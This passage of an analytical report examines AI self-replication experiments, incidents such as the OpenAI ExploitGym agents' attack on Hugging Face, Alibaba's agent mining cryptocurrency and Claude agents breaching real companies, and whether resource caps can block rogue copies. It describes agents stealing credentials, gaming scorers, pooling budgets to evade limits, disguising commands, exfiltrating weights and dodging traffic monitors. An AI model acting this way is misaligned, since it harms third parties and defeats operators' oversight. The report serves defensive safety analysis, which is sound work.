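Refusals greatly lowered the success rates of some of these models. The 122-billion-parameter Qwen model declined 77 of its 124 runs, so it produced a copy in only 7% of all runs. The rate without refusals better shows what a model can do, because anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. The refusals were also inconsistent and depended on how the researchers worded the task.

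The smaller Qwen model did better than the larger one, making 16 copies in 48 runs against 9 in 47. But these samples are small, and the true rates could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 48% for the small model and from 10% to 33% for the large one. The two models also used different harnesses. It is safer to conclude that the small model is about as good at this task. That still matters because its hardware costs much less.

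Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, a model that succeeds one time in three needs an average of 1.5 to 3 hours per copy, or $1.50 to $6 of A100 time. Paying for the second machine during those hours would double this to between $3 and $12. In the growth model for the cheap copy, each new copy cost $144. At $12, a copy that makes a profit of $12 a day could pay for another in one day instead of 12 days. But these experiments did not include the search for hardware, which may be the most expensive part for a copy that has to find its own.

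The two Qwen models tended to fail at different points. The 27-billion-parameter model gained full access in 28 runs and moved the weights in 27 of them, but got the copy running in only 16. The larger model gained full access in 30 runs but launched the second agent in only 15. That agent moved the weights in nine runs, and all nine copies worked. Air and colleagues attributed most of the late failures to a full context or a file transfer that timed out, which better software might fix. They used general-purpose harnesses and did not fine-tune any model for the task, so the success rates probably understate what a determined person could achieve with the same hardware.

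In most of the successful runs, the agent copied the weights from its own machine. In some, it downloaded them from Hugging Face, though nobody had suggested this. An operator who watches for large outgoing transfers would miss such a copy, because the weights go straight from a public website to the new machine.

Newer models also do much better on the same hardware. Claude Opus 4 installed a working copy in 6% of its runs, and Opus 4.6, released nine months later, did so in 81%. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B never succeeded on one A100, while its successor of the same size succeeded in 13% of runs. A hardware limit that stops today's small models may therefore not stop next year's, even if GPU prices don't fall.

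### Copies that make further copies

To test whether a copy could continue the process, Air and colleagues rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. Three had an A100 and the last had an H100. They started Qwen3.6-27B on the first machine with a single prompt. It copied itself to the second machine and launched the new copy, which did the same on the third. The copy on the third machine reached the fourth. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per copy. Renting all four machines for that long would cost about $15 to $27, less than a tenth of the $300 that the mathematics agent could spend on one problem.

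The researchers stopped the experiment at that point, with the last copy still able to continue. One successful chain shows that the sequence is possible, but not how often it would work. In repeated trials with the 122-billion-parameter model, a first copy made a second in 9% of runs, and a second made a third in 6% of runs without refusals. Each of these trials began from a saved version of an earlier success, so the percentages apply to single steps.

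At those rates, with each attempt taking 30 to 60 minutes, a copy would need about 6 to 16 hours on average to make another. Its two H100s would cost between $28 and $125 for that time. The original model succeeded in 19% of its runs, but the copies' lower rates don't necessarily mean that they were worse, because each step used a different target. Air and colleagues found that the copies had mostly kept the original's abilities.

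### When people supply some of the tools

In a 2025 experiment at Fudan University, the agent had access to the second machine from the start. Qwen2.5-32B copied itself in 70% of attempts, according to Air and colleagues. In their own test, a 27-billion-parameter model succeeded in 57% of the runs in which it gained access. The percentages are not directly comparable because the setups differed, but they suggest that models of this size could already copy themselves, once they had access, more than a year before Palisade's results.

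A person can also write ordinary software to do the copying and use the model only for decisions. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, describes a prototype AI worm, a program that spreads between computers with a language model choosing what to do, built by researchers at institutions including the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute and the University of Cambridge. The worm runs an open-weight model from 2025 on the GPUs of machines it has already taken over. The researchers don't name the model, but it fits on one A100 with 80 GB of memory.

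The worm's makers gave it built-in tools for several steps, including replication. An agent that went rogue on its own would have to write or find such tools, so the experiment is weak evidence that a model could work out how to copy itself. It is stronger evidence about what a criminal could build. The researchers kept the worm in an isolated network and withheld some operational details to prevent misuse, according to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*.

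Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI adoption at HIM Business School, is quoted in Live Science as similarly calling Palisade's result "more a worm with a planner attached". That is a fair description of the mechanism, but a planner that can adapt to an unfamiliar machine has a real advantage over a fixed program.

### Fifteen television boxes

The cheapest hardware in any of these experiments was a set of 15 shop-bought Android TV boxes, small computers that connect a television to the internet. The boxes came from little-known brands and cost about $55 each, or $825 in total. Zhou and Freeman (2026) ran a model on them in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a study of household devices for Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities in AI models.

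The model was Google's Gemma4-26B-A4B, a mixture-of-experts model with 26 billion parameters. Even at 4 bits, its weights would take about 13 GB, and no box had more than 4 GB of memory. Each box therefore held two of the model's layers and passed its output to the next. Together, the boxes generated 0.39 tokens per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*.

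That is about 34,000 tokens a day. The example agent from the price calculations generates 500,000 a day, so the boxes would need 15 days to match one day of its output. An A100 running a 27-billion-parameter model can generate up to 37 tokens per second, roughly 95 times the boxes' rate, and $825 would rent one for 17 to 34 days. TV boxes are a poor purchase for running a model, but they matter because millions of similar boxes are already online with little protection, so a copy could hijack them instead of paying for hardware.

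Wallstreetcn's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026) points out that the researchers themselves divided Gemma among the boxes. Their cluster shows that the hardware is sufficient, but an agent using it would also have to arrange the boxes and keep them connected.

#### Which steps small models completed

In a separate test, Qwen3.5-9B, a small model with 9 billion parameters, had to get another model running on unfamiliar hardware. It succeeded on eight of nine types. They included small Nvidia Jetson boards, Apple computers, a Google AI chip and a PC with a gaming card. Qwen installed Meta's Llama 3.1 8B rather than a copy of itself.

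In Anthropic's test, the 9-billion-parameter model succeeded more often at setting up a model when it could pass notes on to later generations, without any fine-tuning. Centrum.cz reports that its success rate rose from 45% to between 61% and 84%, which would reduce the average number of attempts per success from 2.2 to between 1.2 and 1.6. The essay on OpenClaw agents similarly predicted that copies could adapt by editing their own text files.

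Zhou and Freeman tested the complete process, which was harder, by having a model spread from one device to the next across eight emulated Android devices on Google Cloud. They left the devices open, so getting in required no real skill. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 installed a working model on all eight devices in four of five trials and on seven in the other. With only five trials, the true rate of complete success could be anywhere from under 40% to over 95%. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) reports that the researchers describe the result as an upper limit on real-world success because the devices were open.

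GLM-5.2 didn't copy itself either. It has 744 billion parameters, so it ran on a separate server and installed Llama 3.1 8B on the devices. At 4 bits, GLM-5.2 would need 372 GB of memory, or at least five 80 GB GPUs. In practice that means an eight-GPU server, which costs $20 to $32 an hour with H100s. The cheap devices in this test therefore depended on expensive hardware elsewhere. If someone had switched off GLM-5.2's server, the Llama copies could have kept running, but the results give no evidence that they could have spread further.

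No other open-weight model in the test completed the process unless GLM-5.2 directed it. According to Tom's Hardware, the small models could ask a larger model for help but didn't do so usefully. This makes it harder for a copy to operate cheaply by running a small model and buying a stronger model's answers only when it gets stuck, because the small model has to recognise that it is stuck and ask the right question. If the stronger model has to direct the whole job instead, the copy spends much more on tokens.

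#### What hijacked boxes would be worth

Anthropic estimates that, at the speed of the TV boxes, Qwen3.5-9B would need about 28 to 51 hours to set up a model on new hardware, and Gemma would need 71 to 150 hours. At 0.39 tokens per second, Gemma would write roughly 100,000 to 210,000 tokens in that time. A provider would charge less than 40 cents to generate that many at the price given earlier for DeepSeek V3.2, plus the cost of the text the agent reads. An agent with a few dollars of API credit can therefore buy as much output as a hijacked cluster of this size would produce in three to six days.

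Anthropic also considered a much larger network, modelled on Kimwolf, a botnet that infected more than two million devices, mostly Android TV boxes. With 15 devices per copy, a network of two million could run about 133,000 copies of Gemma. But their combined output would only match that of about 40 H100s, which would rent for $100 to $160 an hour. An agent with access to a large company's GPU quota might get the same capacity far more easily than by infecting two million devices.

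Tom's Hardware calculates that setting up a model on two million devices would take around 6,300 years of agent time, even at the fastest speed. The copies would work in parallel, so the elapsed time would be much shorter. If their number doubled every five days, one copy would become 133,000 in about 12 weeks, provided that none disappeared. Zhou and Freeman expect a doubling time of days. By comparison, a conventional worm can reach tens of thousands of vulnerable machines in minutes.

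Sending several gigabytes of weights to each device would also create a lot of traffic, as would passing results between devices for every token. Zhou and Freeman reply that devices could download the weights from public websites and that not every infected device would have to hold part of a model. That would reduce traffic between infected devices, but those running a model would still have to exchange results for every token.

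### Anthropic's forecast for the end of 2026

Zhou and Freeman expect models with at most 30 billion parameters to match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026, if small models keep improving at their historical rate. Small models that spread by copying their own weights might follow soon after. The forecast uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one measure of general ability. The forecast therefore assumes that a small model with GLM-5.2's overall score would also match it at setting up software on unfamiliar devices and recovering from errors.

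That assumption could be wrong in either direction. Developers often train small models to do well on common tests, which may raise their scores more than their ability to finish a long, messy job. But a small model fine-tuned for this one job would need much less general ability.

The forecast remains unconfirmed. La Nouvelle Tribune still called the danger theoretical in November, but it was describing the October study, not a new test. It quotes the researchers as saying that, for now, "the floor and the ceiling don't cross" ("le plancher et le plafond ne se croisent pas"). The floor is the smallest model that can do the whole job, and the ceiling is the largest model the target hardware can hold.

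By May, Palisade's 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, which is below Anthropic's size limit, had already copied itself from start to finish across four machines with better hardware. These were ordinary servers with at least 80 GB of GPU memory, so the same standard software worked on each of them. The TV boxes have at most a twentieth of that memory, and their software varies more. Whether small models can replicate therefore depends a great deal on the machines they have to run on, and Anthropic's forecast is about the cheapest devices.

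The forecast could also come true without much practical effect. A 30-billion-parameter model with GLM-5.2's ability would take up 15 GB at 4 bits per parameter. That is still too much for one TV box, so the model would have to run across several, with the same problems of speed and traffic. It would fit on a gaming card that rents for $124 a month, and a copy running there would be far more useful.

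Zhou and Freeman do not claim TV boxes are the most likely route. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* quotes them on two alternatives, a model that breaks into data centres quickly and one that "scams people for compute credits". Either would give the copy much better hardware. In NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?*, they say slow copies on household devices would be a sign that faster ones were coming, including some good at stealing API keys.

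### Whether agents copy themselves unprompted

Palisade and Anthropic told their agents to replicate, so their results measure ability, not inclination. Zhang and colleagues came closer to measuring inclination in their Kubernetes tests, because they gave the agents an ordinary job and put them under pressure from rising traffic or the threat of termination. According to Air and colleagues' summary, more than half of the models tried to replicate under this kind of pressure.

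An agent that loses points for slow responses has a good reason to start more replicas than it needs, just as an engineer who expects a busy day may add more servers than the service turns out to need. Extra replicas therefore don't necessarily show that an agent wants to survive. Threatening the agent with termination is a better test of self-preservation, although a model may simply continue the story that the threat suggests.

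These tests also needed very little hardware. Agents built on closed models needed only a machine with 8 virtual processors, 32 GB of memory and no GPU. At 5 cents per virtual processor per hour, the price assumed earlier for the two invented companies, such a machine costs 40 cents an hour, so a $300 budget would rent one for about a month, not counting tokens. The 400 virtual processors that the invented web service's agent may add would be enough for 50 of these machines.

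A GPU quota of zero wouldn't affect such replicas. An enforced quota on processors and memory would limit their number even if the agent tried to make more. A limit that appears only in the agent's instructions is weaker because the agent can disobey it, as one agent did with the rule on the grading key.

In other experiments, models tried to escape after being given a reason to. Air and colleagues cite one in which Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to copy out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training. In an experiment by Meinke and colleagues, models sometimes tried to copy their weights to an outside server after learning that their developers planned to replace them.

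Without such a trigger, the behaviour seems to be rare. The UK's AI Security Institute has reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests. That is reassuring for ordinary tasks, but long projects may contain natural versions of the same triggers, such as an email about shutting down a service, and an agent that works for weeks has more chances to come across one. Air and colleagues also argue that training agents to pursue long-term goals could make self-preservation more common, since an agent that is still running is more likely to finish its task.

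A criminal can prompt a model to copy itself, even if it wouldn't do so unprompted. If the criminal hosts an open-weight model, the remaining barriers are the model's ability and the hardware. Palisade's replication chain needed less than $30 worth of hardware.

### Getting hardware and keeping it

Setting up a copy is only one of the skills a rogue agent needs. In 2025, Black, Stickland and colleagues divided replication into four parts: obtaining resources, copying out the model's weights, getting the copy to run on new hardware, and staying there for a long time. RepliBench, their test suite for the UK institute, has 86 tasks in 20 groups. They tested five leading models and concluded that none was a credible threat, although the models succeeded at many parts of replication and were improving quickly.

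The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 task groups. But it had ten attempts at each task, and one success was enough to pass. A model that succeeds in 7% of attempts has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. That success rate is good enough for installing software, where a failed attempt wastes a little time. It is much less useful for opening an account, because a cloud company may block someone who fails several identity checks in a row.

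The models tested in RepliBench could rent a server from a cloud company, but they struggled with identity checks and with building deployments that would last. An agent that already controls its operator's cloud account can skip the identity check, one of the hardest steps, because its operator has already passed it. That advantage may end once the operator notices the copy.

Average success on the UK institute's self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, according to Air and colleagues. An average can hide a weakness in one skill, and a copy that can't keep its server gains little from being good at installing software. If a model had a 60% chance of success at each of the four skills, and the chances were independent, it would complete all four only 13% of the time. With a 90% chance at each, it would complete all four 66% of the time.

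Air and colleagues connected several of these skills in one continuous run, which RepliBench had not done. But their agents never had to pay rent, pass an identity check or find the next machine, and the four-machine chain ended after less than three hours. Air and colleagues think finding machines with suitable GPUs would probably be the main obstacle on the open internet, where few reachable servers have them.

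If copies did find enough machines, defenders might be too slow to stop them. A new copy takes 30 to 60 minutes to make. Companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion, according to figures from the security company Mandiant cited by Air and colleagues. That median covers all kinds of intrusion, including quiet ones, but a copy that occupies a whole GPU slows the owner's work or raises their bill, so some owners would probably notice it sooner.

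The Mirai botnet of 2016 gives a rough idea of how long copies might last on household devices. When internet providers quarantined customers with infected devices, 92% of the infections were gone within 14 days. Without notification, 74% disappeared in the same period, NDTV reports. If infections end at a steady rate, the average one lasts 5.5 days with quarantine and 10.4 days without notification.

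A copy spread over 15 boxes would stop as soon as any one of them dropped out, unless a spare could take over that box's layers. Without a spare, the copy would last an average of about 9 hours with quarantine and 17 hours without it. Gemma takes at least 71 hours to set up the next copy, so the population would shrink quickly either way. A capable model that needed only two boxes would last an average of 66 hours even with quarantine. If it could set up the next copy in the 28 to 51 hours estimated for Qwen3.5-9B, the population could grow.

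## Incidents: agents that used resources beyond their task

Alibaba, OpenAI and Anthropic have each reported that their own agents used resources nobody had given them. The agents took GPU time, passwords and control of other organisations' servers, all of which would be useful to a rogue copy. But in no case is a model confirmed to have run its own weights outside its operator's control. All of these incidents happened during training or testing, where developers often switch off the safeguards that customers get.

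| | Alibaba (published December 2025) | OpenAI (July 2026) | Anthropic (disclosed July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agents had | Sandboxes and training GPUs | Sandboxes and token budgets, some lasting days | Test machines with accidental internet access |
| What they took | GPU time, to mine cryptocurrency | Credentials, data and control of servers | Credentials and data |
| Did a cap stop them? | None reported | Budgets ended single runs but not the attack | None reported |
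| Who noticed first? | Alibaba Cloud's firewall | Hugging Face | Anthropic, up to three months later |
| Did a model copy itself? | None reported | None reported | No, according to Anthropic |

### Training GPUs that mined cryptocurrency

ROME is an open-source agent model that researchers at Alibaba built on Qwen3. Its technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025), describes how they trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. The agent ran code in sandboxes, which are isolated environments, each with its own limits on network access.

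Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The researchers first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker. But the alerts kept returning at irregular intervals, and their times matched episodes in which the agent was running code. The agent had gone beyond its tasks by using GPUs meant for training to mine cryptocurrency and by opening a connection to an outside computer, which could have let someone bypass the firewall.

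The researchers write that the mining raised their costs and took computing power away from training. They don't report how many GPUs the agent used, for how long, or what happened to any coins. The agent used GPUs that Alibaba had already assigned to the training run, so a quota on new hardware would not have prevented the mining, and someone who checked only the number of GPUs would have seen nothing unusual.

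An agent could mine cryptocurrency to turn GPU time into money, which it could keep after losing the GPUs. But it would probably earn little for the GPU time it used. If one GPU mined 50 cents' worth of coins a day (an invented figure), a hundred GPUs would earn $50 a day, roughly enough to rent a single A100. An agent that controlled a hundred GPUs and wanted to run a copy of itself would do much better to run it on one of them.

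*Let It Flow* calls the mining a side effect of reinforcement learning but doesn't explain how mining would have helped with any task. The paper is good evidence that an agent can divert GPUs without anyone asking it to, but much weaker evidence about why the agent did so.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to break into a program through one particular weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each in a sandbox with no direct internet access. Most of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells to the public. OpenAI has not published the agents' token budgets, but says some were far larger than its products allow.

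The tasks included 198 that no model has ever solved, and some of those are probably impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report by METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Most of the attackers hoped to learn how the test was scored so they could fool the scoring software.

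#### How the agents got around their budgets

Each agent had its own budget, but other agents could continue its work after the budget ran out. The agent that started the main message board decided that its task was impossible. About ten hours later, another agent with the same task and a much larger budget found the board, and the first agent shared its notes. The second agent then organised hundreds of others. It also had recruiters look for agents with little budget left and persuade them to try risky experiments, on the grounds that they had less to lose.

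A limit on each agent therefore did not limit the project as a whole. With $300 each, the same as the mathematics agent, the 700 attackers would have had $210,000 in total, almost as much as Epoch AI spent on all of GPT-6 Astra's attempts.

OpenAI also found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the message board. They had more time to explore their surroundings after the intended approach failed. Task difficulty also mattered. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. A large budget is probably much less risky when the agent can solve its task honestly, but an operator who sets hard research problems can't always know in advance which are solvable.

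At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues don't know what killed the agents but think it was an outside process, because the agents had not discussed running out of budget at that time. The attack then lost momentum, which suggests that stopping the runs was effective even though nobody seems to have done it for that purpose.

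#### What the agents controlled

The agents found working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet and used them, together with weaknesses in the company's systems, to run commands on 41 of its production machines and download four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from running code on one machine to administrative access across several groups of servers. They also took over a server that a customer had rented from the cloud company Modal and stored files in someone else's account at another service. None of this computing capacity counted against their token budgets.

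The agents could reach new machines and start programs there, which a self-replicating agent would also have to do. They used that ability to search for information about the test. OpenAI says they took credentials, code and other data, while their own models kept running on OpenAI's hardware. The Hugging Face machines processed datasets and may not have had the GPUs that a large model needs.

Several agents also agreed to experiments that were likely to end their own runs, because the results might help the others. One gave up a very large remaining budget this way. These choices are hard to explain if the agents were trying to survive, though they did try to preserve their work. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, and it classified 66 as having a general interest in getting shared infrastructure or credentials.

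The agents' work also outlasted their runs, and agents that weren't copies of them continued it. On 19 July, agents built on another internal model found key material and code that the earlier agents had left in the package store, and used them to regain administrator access to the store. They then gained control of a group of servers in OpenAI's own cloud and created new network equipment there.

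#### Why the warnings did not stop it

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had several chances to act earlier. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual scanning of the research network. Staff traced it to agents in an ExploitGym test that were using the package store to communicate, but the on-call team advised that the test didn't have to stop.

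On 4 July, the agents sent so much traffic to the store that it went down. Investigators found the next day that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI replaced the store, revoked the agents' credentials and fixed the weakness they had used, then restarted the tests on 7 July. Agents had a new message board within about a day.

Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July, about two days after an agent first ran a command on its servers, and announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI received another alert on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July, nine days after that first command. Those nine days are close to the ten-day median for detecting intrusions in the Mandiant figures cited earlier.

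None of these alerts concerned spending. A test with tens of thousands of agents was going to be expensive anyway, so OpenAI might not have learned much from an unusual bill. The alerts were useful, but the investigation prompted by the first one did not stop the agents.

### Claude agents with accidental internet access

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own security test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes six runs in which Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations. The agents were supposed to attack fictional targets and had been told they had no internet access. They had access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which provided the test environment.

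In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose website matched the name of the fictional target. It obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In another run, an unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped on its own after it identified the system as real.

In the remaining run, Claude Mythos 5 had no money. It set out to publish a malicious software package, which required an account with an email address, and getting the address seemed to require a phone number. The model tried several ways to get money for a number and failed, but then found a free email provider that worked. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems.

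A budget of zero therefore blocked only the paid route. It would be a bigger obstacle to an agent that needed a GPU, because free GPUs are much harder to find than free email accounts. But an agent that can steal credentials might get everything that a copy relying on an API needs without paying.

The earliest of the three incidents happened in April. Anthropic found them all within two days of starting its review in July, so the evidence had been in its records for months. The two affected organisations it managed to contact had not noticed anything.

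According to Anthropic, Claude never copied itself out or deliberately tried to escape. The company considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. That reasonably describes how the agents got online, but it fits Opus 4.7's behaviour less well, because that model kept attacking after it recognised that its target was real.

### How quickly a stolen key could spend money

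An agent or a criminal with a stolen key to an AI account can spend the owner's money until someone cancels the key or the account reaches a cap. The Hugging Face investigation gives an idea of how fast they could spend it. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 of free API credit in six days to have AI agents read more than a thousand very long transcripts. That is about $67,000 a day, more than four times the average daily cost of converting Bun.

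This was legitimate work, and OpenAI had raised the investigators' rate limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens per minute. Suppose a thief had a key with the same limit and tokens cost an average of $1 per million.

| | 40 million tokens a minute | 400 million tokens a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum cost per hour | $2,400 | $24,000 |
| Time to reach a $300 cap | 7.5 minutes | 45 seconds |
| Cost before an alert that arrives after 12 hours | $28,800 | $288,000 |

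Most accounts have far lower rate limits, which act as a rough spending cap even if the owner hasn't set one. A large company may need much higher limits. The lower limit in the table would be enough to run about 2,800 copies of the example agent that takes 500 steps a day.

An enforced spending cap protects an account's owner well against a thief who tries to empty the account in an afternoon, but it does little against one who spends slowly to keep access.

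### How often this happens

Claude broke into real systems in about one of every 23,500 runs that Anthropic reviewed. Of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI started in its tests, 1,200 (between 1% and 6%) were on the message board. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. These figures measure different things, but they suggest that an agent's behavior depends heavily on its circumstances, such as whether it has an impossible task and hundreds of cheating peers or is working alone on an ordinary bug.

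None of the figures measures how often everyday agents misuse resources. OpenAI reports that using its normal product setup and instructions made agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym. If that preliminary result holds up, the tests greatly overstate the risk from customers' agents. But the same companies run many agents internally without those protections, and these agents may have access to far more computing power.

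The known cases are also only those that somebody noticed and chose to publish. Alibaba's researchers found the mining because it produced suspicious network traffic, and Anthropic searched its records because of OpenAI's disclosure. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern. The true number of incidents could be much higher, but nobody can estimate it from these cases.

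Even the Hugging Face attack is only partly understood. OpenAI limited the outside investigation to events up to 13 July, which left out the later intrusion into its own systems. Wijk and colleagues had to rely on AI agents for much of their analysis, and the agents under investigation had disguised commands in about 7% of the transcripts. The investigators also did not examine whether those agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR wants independent investigators to examine that question after serious incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The question is especially important for self-replication because these agents had some of the necessary skills but no obvious reason to copy themselves.

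Cotra, one of the investigators, thinks the next incident could be much worse. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written in a personal capacity in late August, she predicted that within six months leading agents would probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company. It would run on the company's own hardware, so it would not have to earn money or rent a GPU. She bases this partly on how quickly the problem has grown, from single agents that altered their tests to more than a thousand that worked together. She also notes that the July agents were trying to fool scoring software and made little effort to hide from people.

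The same agents give some reason to doubt that forecast. During the period that Wijk and colleagues studied, the agents worked for days and used a great deal of computing power, but didn't find a general way to fool the scorer. A hidden operation would have to deceive people as well as software, and keep doing so while the company searched for it. But OpenAI took nine days to connect an attack to its agents, which had barely tried to hide it from people.

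## Analysis: whether a cap that permits useful work can block a rogue copy

A cap can permit useful work and still block a rogue copy only if the copy needs more of some resource than the work does. For example, an agent that rewrites a program needs no GPU, while a self-hosted copy normally needs at least one. If the operator gives that agent plenty of tokens but no GPUs, the agent can still do its work, but a copy becomes much harder to run. This approach fails for an agent that adds GPU servers whenever customers need them, because its ordinary work takes far more hardware than a copy does.

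### The blocking condition

For each resource, let *u* be the amount that the useful task needs, *k* the amount that the copy needs, and *m* the cap. A set of caps permits the task if *m* is at least *u* for every resource. It blocks the copy if *m* is below *k* for at least one resource. To do both, an operator has to find a resource for which

*u* ≤ *m* < *k*

A cap on a resource can allow the task and block the copy only if the copy needs more of that resource (*k*) than the task does (*u*). Such a resource is separable. If the copy needs no more of any resource than the task does, any set of caps that lets the task finish also lets the copy run.

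A single money limit often can't permit useful work and also block a rogue copy, because it limits only the total spent across all resources. Claude's rewrite of gotree used $251 worth of tokens, so a limit that permits it must be at least $251. Running a copy on one A100 costs about $36 a day, so the same sum would keep it running for about a week. Two separate limits, $251 of API credit and no GPUs, permit the rewrite and block the copy, but only if the agent can't exchange one resource for the other. If the operator puts the $251 on a payment card, the agent can spend it on a GPU.

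Separate limits on each resource can block every copy that a money cap can. At the same prices, a copy that is too expensive for a cap that permits the task must need more of at least one resource than the task does. A money cap is still useful against very large copies. Running the closed model assumed earlier on 64 H100s costs $160 to $256 an hour, so $251 would run it for about 60 to 95 minutes.

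An operator has to set a cap before knowing exactly how much the task will need. Epoch AI's $300 limit ruled out solutions to Erdős problems that GPT-6 Astra later found for up to $1,384. A $1,400 limit would have permitted them all but left $1,150 unspent on a problem that cost $250 to solve. A rogue copy could use that unspent money even if the agent did its job properly.

The amount of compute the copy needs depends on how long it has to run. Starting the 27-billion-parameter copy takes at most one GPU-hour, while running it for a month takes 730. A lasting operation, by definition, continues after the original budget runs out, so no cap on that budget can directly prevent it. A cap can only stop the copy from starting or give it less time to find other resources.

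### The test for three agents

The table applies the condition to three agents from earlier sections. The coding agent has a job like the gotree rewrite, which took 14 hours. The research agent has one H100 for ten hours, as in PostTrainBench. The third agent works for the invented model-serving company and may add as many as 160 H100s. Unless otherwise noted, the copy is the 27-billion-parameter model on one GPU.

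| Resource | What the copy needs | Coding agent | Research agent | Model-serving agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs held at once | 1 | Separable | Not separable | Not separable |
| Total GPU-hours | 1 to start, 730 for a month | Separable | Separable beyond 10 hours | Not separable |
| Duration | Up to 1 hour to start | Separable beyond 14 hours | Separable beyond 10 hours | Not separable |
| Outgoing traffic | 54 GB, or almost none with public weights | Separable if the copy sends its weights | Separable if the copy sends its weights | Separable for closed weights |
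| API credit | None, or about $12 a day for an API-dependent copy | Not separable | Separable beyond about 9 hours | Not separable |
| Number of agents | 1 more | Separable if one agent does the task | Separable | Separable if one agent does the task |
| New accounts or payments | At least 1 to rent hardware elsewhere | Separable | Separable | Separable |

#### GPUs and time

A GPU cap of zero works well for the coding agent, provided that the operator also limits the size of ordinary servers.

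The research agent and the small copy each need one GPU. A one-GPU cap still blocks larger copies, but GPU memory is a better measure than GPU count. The 122-billion-parameter model needs two H100s at 8 bits, but at 4 bits its weights take 61 GB and fit on one. At 8 bits, it would also fit on a single H200, which has 141 GB of memory.

A cap of ten GPU-hours lets the research agent finish its job. It also lets a copy start and run for the rest of the ten hours, but not for a whole day. The operator also needs the limit on GPUs held at once, because otherwise the agent could use ten GPUs for an hour and run a much larger model.

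A time limit has to apply to every server the agent starts, not just to the agent's own session. An operator could have each server shut down after a fixed period unless someone renews it. For the coding and research agents, that period can be a few hours longer than the task. Choosing a period is much harder for a service that has to run all the time.

#### Network traffic

Most coding work sends out far less data than a rogue copy would if it sent its own weights. At 40 characters a line, Bun's 535,496 lines of code take up about 21 MB, so an agent could upload the whole program more than 200 times a day under a 5 GB daily cap. Sending the 119 GB of weights for the 122-billion-parameter model would take 24 days under the same cap. Sending the 27-billion-parameter model's weights would take 11 days at 16 bits, but less than three at 4 bits.

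The cap does not block a copy if the new machine downloads the weights from a public website, as some did in the experiments of Air and colleagues. The agent then has to send only instructions and a few small files. Traffic limits are therefore most useful for protecting closed models, whose weights a copy cannot download elsewhere.

Suppose the model-serving company ran its own closed model, with the same 525 GB of weights on each server. A server that writes 2,000 tokens per second produces about 173 million a day. If each token takes 100 bytes, including the formatting that web services add, the server sends customers about 17 GB a day. A cap of 25 GB a day leaves room for that, but a single server would need at least three weeks to send out the weights. So the company can usefully cap its traffic, though not its GPUs.

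#### API credit, agents and accounts

A cap on API credit that is high enough for coding work would not block a copy that depends on an API. The gotree rewrite cost about $18 an hour, while the example copy, which uses DeepSeek V3.2, costs about $12 a day. The research agent's budget would run the copy for less time. One PostTrainBench job used $4.62 worth of tokens, enough to run the same copy for about nine hours.

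The effect of a limit on the number of agents depends on how the platform counts them. If a platform permits one agent and counts every new session, a copy cannot start there. But a copy that runs as an ordinary program might not count as an agent. The Bun port used 64 agents at its peak, so a limit of 64 could leave room for dozens of copies when the project needed fewer agents.

None of the three tasks requires the agent to open an account or pay anyone new. A copy that rents hardware elsewhere has to do at least one of these, unless it uses someone else's account. A ban on new accounts and payments therefore comes closer than any other limit in the table to blocking an outside copy without interfering with the three agents. Withholding a payment card is easy, but preventing new accounts is harder because many services are free. Claude Mythos 5, for example, found a free email provider.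 The ban also does not affect a copy that stays on the operator's own servers.

#### Limits meant for people

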